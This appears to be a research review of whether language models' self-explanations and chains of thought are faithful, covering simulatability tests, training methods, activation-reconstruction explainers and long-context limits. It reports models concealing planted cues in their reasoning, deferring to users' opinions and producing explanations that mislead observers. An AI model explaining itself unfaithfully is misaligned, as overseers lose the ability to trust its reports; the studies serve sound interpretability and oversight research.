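The gain from explanations also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models of different strength predict a model's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger observer had less to gain because it was already better without explanations on some kinds of question. Observers could decline to predict, so part of the improvement may come from their becoming more willing to guess. Human participants also improved with explanations.

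Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested fixed templates against freer text. Their data were 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other. For the templates, a program estimated which sentence or word had influenced the model most and inserted it into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These are the gains in percentage points:

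| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with a sentence and a word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with a word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Selected evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's own reasoning, before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

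The template with a sentence was much more useful than the explanations that models wrote after answering. But the template with a single word was useless, so what fills the slots matters more than having them.

Free reasoning gave the best results, but much of the gain wasn't specific to the model. When the observer used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage, such as the fact that it doesn't contain the answer. An explanation can therefore score well on simulatability partly because it helps the observer do the task.

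The two measures can also differ in the other direction. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could use them to predict anything.

### Training on the most influential word

Four studies published between December 2025 and August 2026 tried to train models to explain themselves faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) uses the most restricted format, in which the explanation concerns a single word.

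The models were Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and one of the tasks was to judge whether a short post is positive or negative. To create the training explanations, a program blanked out each word *w* of a text *x* in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer *ŷ* fell:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

For "I hate waking up early", the word with the largest fall might be "hate". The model then learned to explain its answer in one of three ways: by naming the word, by rewriting the text with the word blanked out, or by replacing the word so that the answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit did change the answer. These are the percentages for the positive-or-negative task:

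| Explanation | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the word | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Blanks out the word | 10.2 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Replaces the word | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 59.5 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training the models on the correct answers to the tasks did not have this effect.

A score of 30% is close to the highest the models could have reached when naming words, if that ceiling is about the same after training as before. The training explanations used the most influential word, and blanking it out changed the answer in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. In the remaining cases, no single word would have changed the answer, because with only two possible answers, the most influential word will change it if any word can. The test also marks "hate" as unfaithful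 when "awful" later in the same sentence is enough to keep the answer negative, although "hate" may well have contributed.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. A 13-billion-parameter model trained to name words in the posts improved by 7.2 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points on news topics. The words it named also changed with the task, and for news they included "Iraq" and "Google". Training to blank out or replace words didn't transfer reliably to new tasks.

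### Rewarding reasoning that helps an observer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The training signal was simulatability, which is how well the reasoning lets another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In the main experiments, they ran the model on two-option questions with and without an added cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the question with the cue and predicted the first model's answer to the question without it.

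When the simulator predicted wrongly, the first model rewrote its reasoning up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training made the first model more likely to produce the successful versions and less likely to produce the misleading originals. The researchers also had the simulator predict without seeing the reasoning, and weighted the examples according to whether the reasoning had helped or misled the simulator.

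In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when their husband had said he wanted it, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned this opinion but justified its agreement by calling the offence minor. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view. It still deferred to the user, but a reader could now predict that it would have answered differently if the user hadn't given an opinion.

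For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, training raised the main score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The score combines how often the simulator identifies influential cues with how often it correctly rules out the others. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator identified 12% of the influential cues before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%.

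The gains were much smaller on more general changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", where the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, this rise came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning.

Training also barely improved the score for cues against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose only from 53 to 57 for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and general changes.

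### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a simpler reward. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model explains that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stays late", the model might answer that Jordan wants to take credit. If the answer changes this way, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

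Let *I* be 1 if the added words changed the answer and 0 if not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions them and 0 if not. The reward is 1 when *I* = *M* and 0 otherwise. The added words changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time. The final measure is the correlation between *I* and *M*, which is 0 for such a model.

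After training, the correlation for added words was 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For added opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it was 0.66 and 0.61. If the errors were split evenly between the two kinds, 0.66 would mean the model was right in about 83% of cases.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the addition had changed their answer. This worked well, but when these models had to explain their answers in prose, they often still wrote that the word made no difference. Recognizing an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. (The text gives exactly the same correlations for opinions in both experiments, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.)

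The reward has two problems. First, the labels for which additions were influential came from the first version of the model, and nobody updated them as training changed the model. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. Second, the program detects a mention by looking for forms of the added word, so an explanation saying that the word "secretly" played no role would count as mentioning it.

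Training on one kind of addition transferred only weakly to the other. Llama trained only on added words reached a correlation of 0.18 on added opinions, and Qwen showed no such effect.

### Explanations that mislead strong observers

For open-ended explanations, Karvonen and colleagues (August 2026) trained models on structured reports with fixed sections for the observed behaviour, supported causes, refuted causes and a final answer. Each cause came with experimental evidence.

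The researchers had expected that writing such a report would let the model reason about its own behaviour, but they found no consistent advantage over a plain paragraph, possibly because the format requires experimental results. The investigator that wrote the training reports had run the experiments, but the trained model has to supply results without running any.

Five observer models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped only the weak observers and misled the strong ones.

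Whether the explanations improve an observer's predictions can depend on how accurate the observer is without them. Suppose the explanations imply the right prediction 70% of the time and every observer follows them. An observer who would have been right 60% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points in accuracy, and one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 10.

A test with planted hints shows what the models had learned. The table gives how often each model attributed its answer to the hint, when the hint had changed the answer and when it had not:

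| Model and hint | Before: mattered / didn't | After: mattered / didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% / 1% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in a quiz | 9% / 1% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 61% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in a quiz | 38% / 3% | 70% / 29% |

The small model went from almost never naming the hint as a cause of its answer to naming it about equally often whether or not it had an effect. The cases where the hint had an effect would, on their own, have shown a large improvement. The large model learned to distinguish the cases to some extent, but it also named the hint much more often when it had no effect.

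### Why the results differ

The experiments with cues and added words differ from a real conversation mainly in how many possible causes the model has to consider. In the experiments, the researchers choose one candidate cause, and the model only has to determine whether it mattered. That is close to a yes-or-no question, even when the answer is a paragraph. In a real conversation, the cause could be any word, an interaction between several words, or something the model learned in training.

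The best evidence for this comes from Hase and Potts, because they used the same general method on both kinds of problem. The gain was over 30 points with planted cues and about two with general changes. Karvonen and colleagues got better results with yes-or-no questions than with full explanations, which is also consistent with this.

The quality of the training data also differs. Doi, Hase, Cheah and their colleagues all got their labels by running the model on changed inputs, whereas Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their own reports are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

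The scores also measure different things. Doi and colleagues counted how often an edit changed the answer, but in most of their texts changing a single word could not do this. Cheah and colleagues measured a correlation on balanced data. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much explanations helped an observer that had already read the whole conversation, which leaves less for an explanation to add when the observer is strong. This may help explain why they found no benefit from untrained explanations when *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did. They suggest the results differed because the earlier study used classification decisions about tables of data rather than unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

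For anyone using such explanations now, it helps to ask about one specific factor at a time and to include factors that didn't matter, to check whether the model reports every factor as an influence.

### Scoring free text by reconstruction

A different approach is to score an explanation by how much of the model's internal state it preserves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one of the target's activations, *h*, and writes a description *z* in ordinary prose. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the error

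$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

where AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. Nobody has to supply correct explanations for this stage, although the two models first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code in their wording.

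But the text can still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer falsely wrote that it mentions a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such an error may barely worsen the reconstruction, because the name of a real chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved.

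Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the input. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of individual claims. These checks apply only to claims about the input, because there is no text to check a claim about what the model intends or suspects against.

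Reconstruction also measures what an activation contains, which may not be what caused the output. The researchers tested causation separately by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, changed related words to match, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

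When Karvonen and colleagues gave such descriptions to observers who had to predict the effect of prompt edits, the predictions didn't improve. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered, so the observer had to guess the link. In other experiments, the descriptions did help an investigating agent find the source of the problem in a model deliberately trained to misbehave. They seem more useful for suggesting possible causes to test than for establishing which causes are real.

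### Deriving the explanation from a causal model

In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) derive explanations from a structural causal model instead of asking a language model for them. A structural causal model is a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes. They use a small set of logical rules to turn these equations into an answer to a "why" question.

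A simple invented example shows the idea. Let *D* be a plant's distance from the window in metres, *L* its hours of light and *H* its height in centimetres:

$$L = 10 - 2D, \qquad H = 5 + 3L$$

The average plant stands 2 metres from the window, gets 6 hours of light and is 23 centimetres tall. One plant stands 4 metres away, gets 2 hours and is 11 centimetres tall. To explain why it is short, a program looks up what height depends on, finds that this plant's light is below average, and repeats the procedure for light. The resulting explanation is that the plant is short because it gets little light, and it gets little light because it is far from the window. The order of the steps separates the direct cause from the indirect one, and the signs in the equations determine whether increasing a cause increases or decreases its effect.

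A language model could write the same sentence from general knowledge, so its explanation might not change when the equations do. If a lamp at the back of the room meant that distant plants got more light, the first equation would have a plus sign and the explanation derived from the equations would change, but a language model might still give the distance from the window as the cause.

The explanation is faithful to the equations by construction, but the equations could still be wrong. Zečević and colleagues compared their explanations with human causal judgements in everyday domains. Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the causal model is correct.

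To explain a language model in this way, someone would first need a causal model of it. The graphs that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues built from concepts such as headache are an early attempt at one. A program could derive explanations from such a graph, but they would be only as faithful to the language model as the graph is, and testing the graph's faithfulness would again require interventions.

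## Limits set by context length

Most of the experiments so far used short texts, such as a five-sentence story or a quiz question. An accident report or a patient's file can have hundreds of sentences, and this length causes four problems. The text may not fit in the context window. Even if it fits, the model may overlook or confuse parts of it. The model may find the right facts but make a mistake in a long explanation. And the number of possible causal links grows much faster than the length of the text.

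### How the number of possible links grows

A text with *n* sentences contains this many pairs of sentences:

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five sentences form 10 pairs and 500 form 124,750, so a text 100 times as long has more than 12,000 times as many pairs. If two sentences can also together cause a third, as lightning and a match can cause a fire, the short text has 30 such combinations and the long one has about 62 million.

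Almost none of these possible links are real. If a program judges each pair separately and wrongly accepts 1% of the unrelated ones, it will usually make no such mistake in a five-sentence story, but it will accept over 1,200 false links in the long text. These could easily outnumber the true links.

GLUCOSE avoids listing pairs by asking ten questions about each sentence, which makes 50 queries for five sentences and 5,000 for 500. The number of queries grows in proportion to the text, but each query becomes harder because the cause may be in any of 499 other sentences instead of four. Many queries have no answer, but the GLUCOSE workers filled in 4.5 of the ten dimensions on average, which would still mean about 2,250 explanations for the long text. At the rates they earned, having three workers explain every sentence would cost $2,400 and take about 220 hours.

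The explanations also have to agree with each other. Mostafazadeh and colleagues scored each dimension of each sentence separately, without checking for consistency, and they describe predicting all of them together as considerably harder. Suppose Omar's phone dies on a trip and he can't call a taxi. A model might generate the explanation that he forgot his charger when asked about the phone, and that his charger was broken when asked about the taxi. Each explanation is plausible and could get full marks, even though the two disagree. Fifty explanations make 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and 5,000 make about 12.5 million.

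### When the facts did not fit

The T5 models that generated entailment trees could take at most 512 tokens of input, enough for about 25 facts. The program that Dalvi and colleagues used to select those facts from the EntailmentBank collection found 66.1% of the necessary ones on average.

An entailment tree needs all its leaf facts, so this average overstates how well the search worked. In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that EntailmentWriter's search found every necessary fact for only 34.7% of questions. For the rest, even a perfect tree generator would have failed to match the reference tree.

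Fitting the facts into the input was not enough, though. When Dalvi and colleagues supplied all the right facts among irrelevant ones, every input had about 30 sentences, whatever the size of the tree. The results by tree size therefore show what happens when the explanation gets longer and the input doesn't:

| Steps in reference tree | Questions | Choice of facts (F1) | Whole tree correct (%) |
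|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 28 | 87.3 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5 | 0 |

For the largest trees, EntailmentWriter still chose most of the right facts, but it never assembled them correctly.

### Retrieving facts between steps

Ribeiro and colleagues' system, IRGR, retrieves a few facts at a time, so it doesn't need them all at once. It writes one step of the tree, then uses that step to search again. It stops when a step concludes with the hypothesis.

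The search compares vectors that represent meaning. One vector, **q**ₜ, represents the hypothesis *h* together with the previous step *s*ₜ₋₁, and each fact *c* in the collection *C* has its own vector **c**. The probability of retrieving a fact is

$$P(c \mid h, s_{t-1}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{q}_t)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\mathbf{c'} \cdot \mathbf{q}_t)}$$

so facts that resemble the hypothesis and the latest step come first. In one example, the hypothesis is that people can recycle notebook paper many times. The model combines the facts that paper is recyclable and that notebook paper is a kind of paper, and concludes that notebook paper is recyclable. The program then removes the two used facts from the input and adds the new step, which leaves room for other facts. The next step combines the conclusion with a definition of "recyclable" and completes the tree.

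The first search is the hardest because no earlier step guides it. To explain why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack, the tree must include the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which shares almost no words with the hypothesis. IRGR therefore retrieves its first 15 facts using the hypothesis alone, and the rest using the hypothesis and facts it has already found.

With the full collection, these percentages of trees were entirely correct:

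| System | Whole tree correct (%) |
|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, 11 billion parameters | 2.9 |
| IRGR, one search using only the hypothesis | 3.2 |
| IRGR, one search that also uses facts already found | 8.2 |
| IRGR, new search before every step | 11.5 |

IRGR scored four times as high as EntailmentWriter with a model less than a tenth the size. More of the gain came from improving the first search than from repeating it. When both systems received the right facts, IRGR did about as well as an EntailmentWriter of the same size, so its advantage was in finding facts rather than writing steps.

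It also didn't make long explanations possible. In the task with retrieval, IRGR got no tree with three or more steps entirely right.

An early mistake can spoil later steps, because each search depends on the step before. If the model's first conclusion about notebook paper merely repeats that it is a kind of paper, the next search will favour facts about kinds of paper over facts about recycling. IRGR can't withdraw a step. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't measure how often errors spread this way, but when they supplied correct intermediate conclusions, the search found every necessary fact for 51.5% of questions. They treat this as an upper bound because the model's own conclusions are often wrong.

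In a reading of 50 flawed trees from the task with irrelevant sentences, wrong or missing facts were the main problem in 52%. In a separate check of the search, the facts it missed were on average three steps below the hypothesis in the tree, compared with 2.3 for those it found.

### Long inputs in 2025 and 2026

A collection of facts the size of EntailmentBank's can now fit in a model's context window. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both have context windows of about a million tokens, according to their documentation. At roughly 20 tokens per fact, the whole collection would take up less than a quarter of that.

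Output length is a tighter limit, at 128,000 tokens for both models. If a GLUCOSE statement and its rule take about 50 tokens, 2,250 explanations would just fit, but 5,000 would not. A one-token verdict on each of the 124,750 pairs would use almost the entire output. A program can avoid this limit by sending several requests, but then it has to check that the answers agree.

Tasks too long for the context window still need some way to select what goes into it. OpenAI writes that its models have historically summarized their work during long sessions, and that GPT-6 Astra introduces a new way to preserve and retrieve context in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its outputs using its own notes. Notes and summaries carry a risk similar to IRGR's. If they omit a detail that later turns out to be the cause, the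 model can't use that detail unless it goes back to the original text.

Finding stated facts in a long input is close to solved for the strongest models. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of retrieving eight hidden items from inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million tokens.

Following links from one fact to another is harder. In the GraphWalks test, a model receives a list of the connections in a large graph. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 97.5 at a million tokens when finding the points that lead directly to a given point. When searching outwards over several links, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The first task resembles finding an event's direct causes and the second resembles following a causal chain,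 but real documents seldom list their causal links.

The position of information in the input can matter too. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school maths problem among other text, either at the end of the input or in the middle. The other text was worked solutions to similar problems, unanswered problems, or unrelated prose. With worked solutions and an input of 64,000 tokens, the percentages of correct answers were:

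| Company | Older model: end / middle | Newer model: end / middle |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash: 96 / 8 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 100 / 68 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX: 90 / 56 | GLM-5.1: 96 / 98 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2: 98 / 98 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 100 / 96 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k2.5: 98 / 92 | Kimi-K2.6: 94 / 96 |

Three of the newer models had essentially no trouble. But when the surrounding text consisted of unanswered problems, all four newer models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and the length. Unrelated prose had almost no effect on most of the older models tested with it.

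Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. Some of the failures may also come from confusion about which question to answer, rather than from memory, because the prompt is full of unanswered questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this might partly explain their results. Among the five older models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. An explainer could make a similar mistake with a long maintenance log, by giving the cause of last month's pump failure when asked about this month's.

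A restricted output format doesn't prevent such problems. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of outputs, alongside DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at about 20,000. All three models made least use of evidence in the middle. (The longer LongBench tasks may also be harder in other ways.)

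### Causal links across whole documents

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of causal explanation in long texts. The researchers collected 292 research papers whose authors had drawn a diagram of causes and effects. They removed each diagram and explicit references to it, then asked language models to reconstruct it from the text.

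The texts averaged about 40,500 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens, so almost all fit easily in the models' context windows. The average diagram had 25 events and 37 of the 600 possible directed links. The models had to answer in JSON and were given the number of events to include.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 score of 0.535 for events and links together. Another language model judged that the text or the diagram supported most of Opus 4.5's links, giving them a precision of 0.85, but Opus 4.5 recovered only about 30% of the links in the diagrams. The models reversed under 1.1% of the links that matched.

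This pattern suggests that the models identified links as they came up rather than checking every possible pair. This approach produces fewer false links but misses many true ones. The score is also strict, because the diagrams reflect the researchers' choices about what to include, and about 12% of the events in them don't appear in the text.

Saklad and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning rather than identifying the events, because scores stayed low when they supplied all the event names. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.551 with the names supplied, but this score covers only the links between events, while its score without the names also included the events themselves, which are easier. Its recall for links rose from about 0.31 without the names to 0.54 with them. The two conditions used different scoring methods, so the comparison is rough, but choosing the same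 events as the researchers seems to have been a large part of the difficulty.

Text length made little difference to the models' scores, which changed by −0.03 to +0.08 between the shortest and longest quarters of the texts. Scores depended much more on how explicitly a text mentioned the events, and were about half as high for the least explicit texts as for the most explicit. Longer texts tended to be somewhat more explicit, which may have hidden a small effect of length.

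*PubMedCausal* (2026), which introduces a set of annotated biomedical texts, also describes implicit causal links, and those that cross sentence boundaries, as especially difficult for language models. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026) tests whether models can identify the direct cause of a news event from a set of articles, some deliberately irrelevant. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model doesn't have to search all the possible links.

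A 500-sentence document now fits in a model's input, so a program no longer has to select 25 facts and risk leaving out the cause. Finding all the important links, especially when the text only implies them, and keeping thousands of explanations consistent are still difficult. EntailmentWriter's failure on trees with more than a few steps is poor evidence of how long an explanation a 2026 model can write correctly.

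### Training on explanations and longer problems

Writing out the steps can help a model with problems longer than those it trained on. In *Show Me How It's Done*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5 on ListOps, a set of nested calculations. Here is a short example with the kind of explanation the model learned to write:

```
Problem:  [MIN 5 20 [MAX 12 26 [MED 1 23 [SUM 15 27 1]]]]

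SUM  15 + 27 + 1 = 43, keep the last digit   → 3
MED  middle value of 1, 3, 23                → 3
MAX  largest of 12, 26, 3                    → 26
MIN  smallest of 5, 20, 26                   → 5
```

The training problems had 50 to 100 tokens, counting every number, operator and closing bracket. The researchers then tested T5-large, with 770 million parameters, on problems of 100 to 200 tokens:

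| Training examples | 50–100 tokens | 100–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| Explanations and answers | 99.5% | 91.2% |

The model that wrote explanations did far better on the longer problems than the model that didn't. But its accuracy also fell more as the problems grew, by 8.3 percentage points compared with 2.4, so the explanations helped mainly by teaching it to solve the problems at all. T5-large also needed far fewer training examples when they included explanations. It reached 66.1% with 2,000 explained examples, about the same as with 98,000 unexplained ones.

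The benefit didn't extend to larger numbers. Models trained on numbers from 0 to 9 scored only about 30% to 33% on numbers up to 29, with or without explanations. Ballout and colleagues didn't test their most detailed style of explanation on the longer problems because the output might not have fit within T5's context length. They scored only the final answers, so the results don't show how often the steps were right. ListOps steps are calculations with one correct result, which makes them much easier to write correctly than the causes of an event.

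### Which steps of a chain matter

A longer explanation gives a reader more to check, but some steps may not influence the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by changing one step in a chain of reasoning, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then deleted everything after the changed step and measured the model's confidence in the right answer.

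Their measure of confidence, LD, is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable. The influence of a step is the percentage by which this margin falls:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the influence is −50, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after the researchers damaged its reasoning.

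They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 problems for each of three tasks. These are the steps with the greatest influence:

| Task | Steps in chain | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their step counts fit this only loosely, since the peaks range from 63% to 100%. For two models on the logic puzzles, the last step had the most influence.

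Deleting the later steps also makes the results harder to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a change near the end may have little effect because the earlier steps already contain enough information to give the answer. Replacing a step and keeping the rest would better separate this explanation from others. The models tested were also small, and their chains were short by the standards of current reasoning models.

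Gemma answered 99% of the logic puzzles correctly, but the average influence of its reasoning steps was −52.5. Damaging its written reasoning made it more confident in its answers, even though that reasoning looked like the basis for them.
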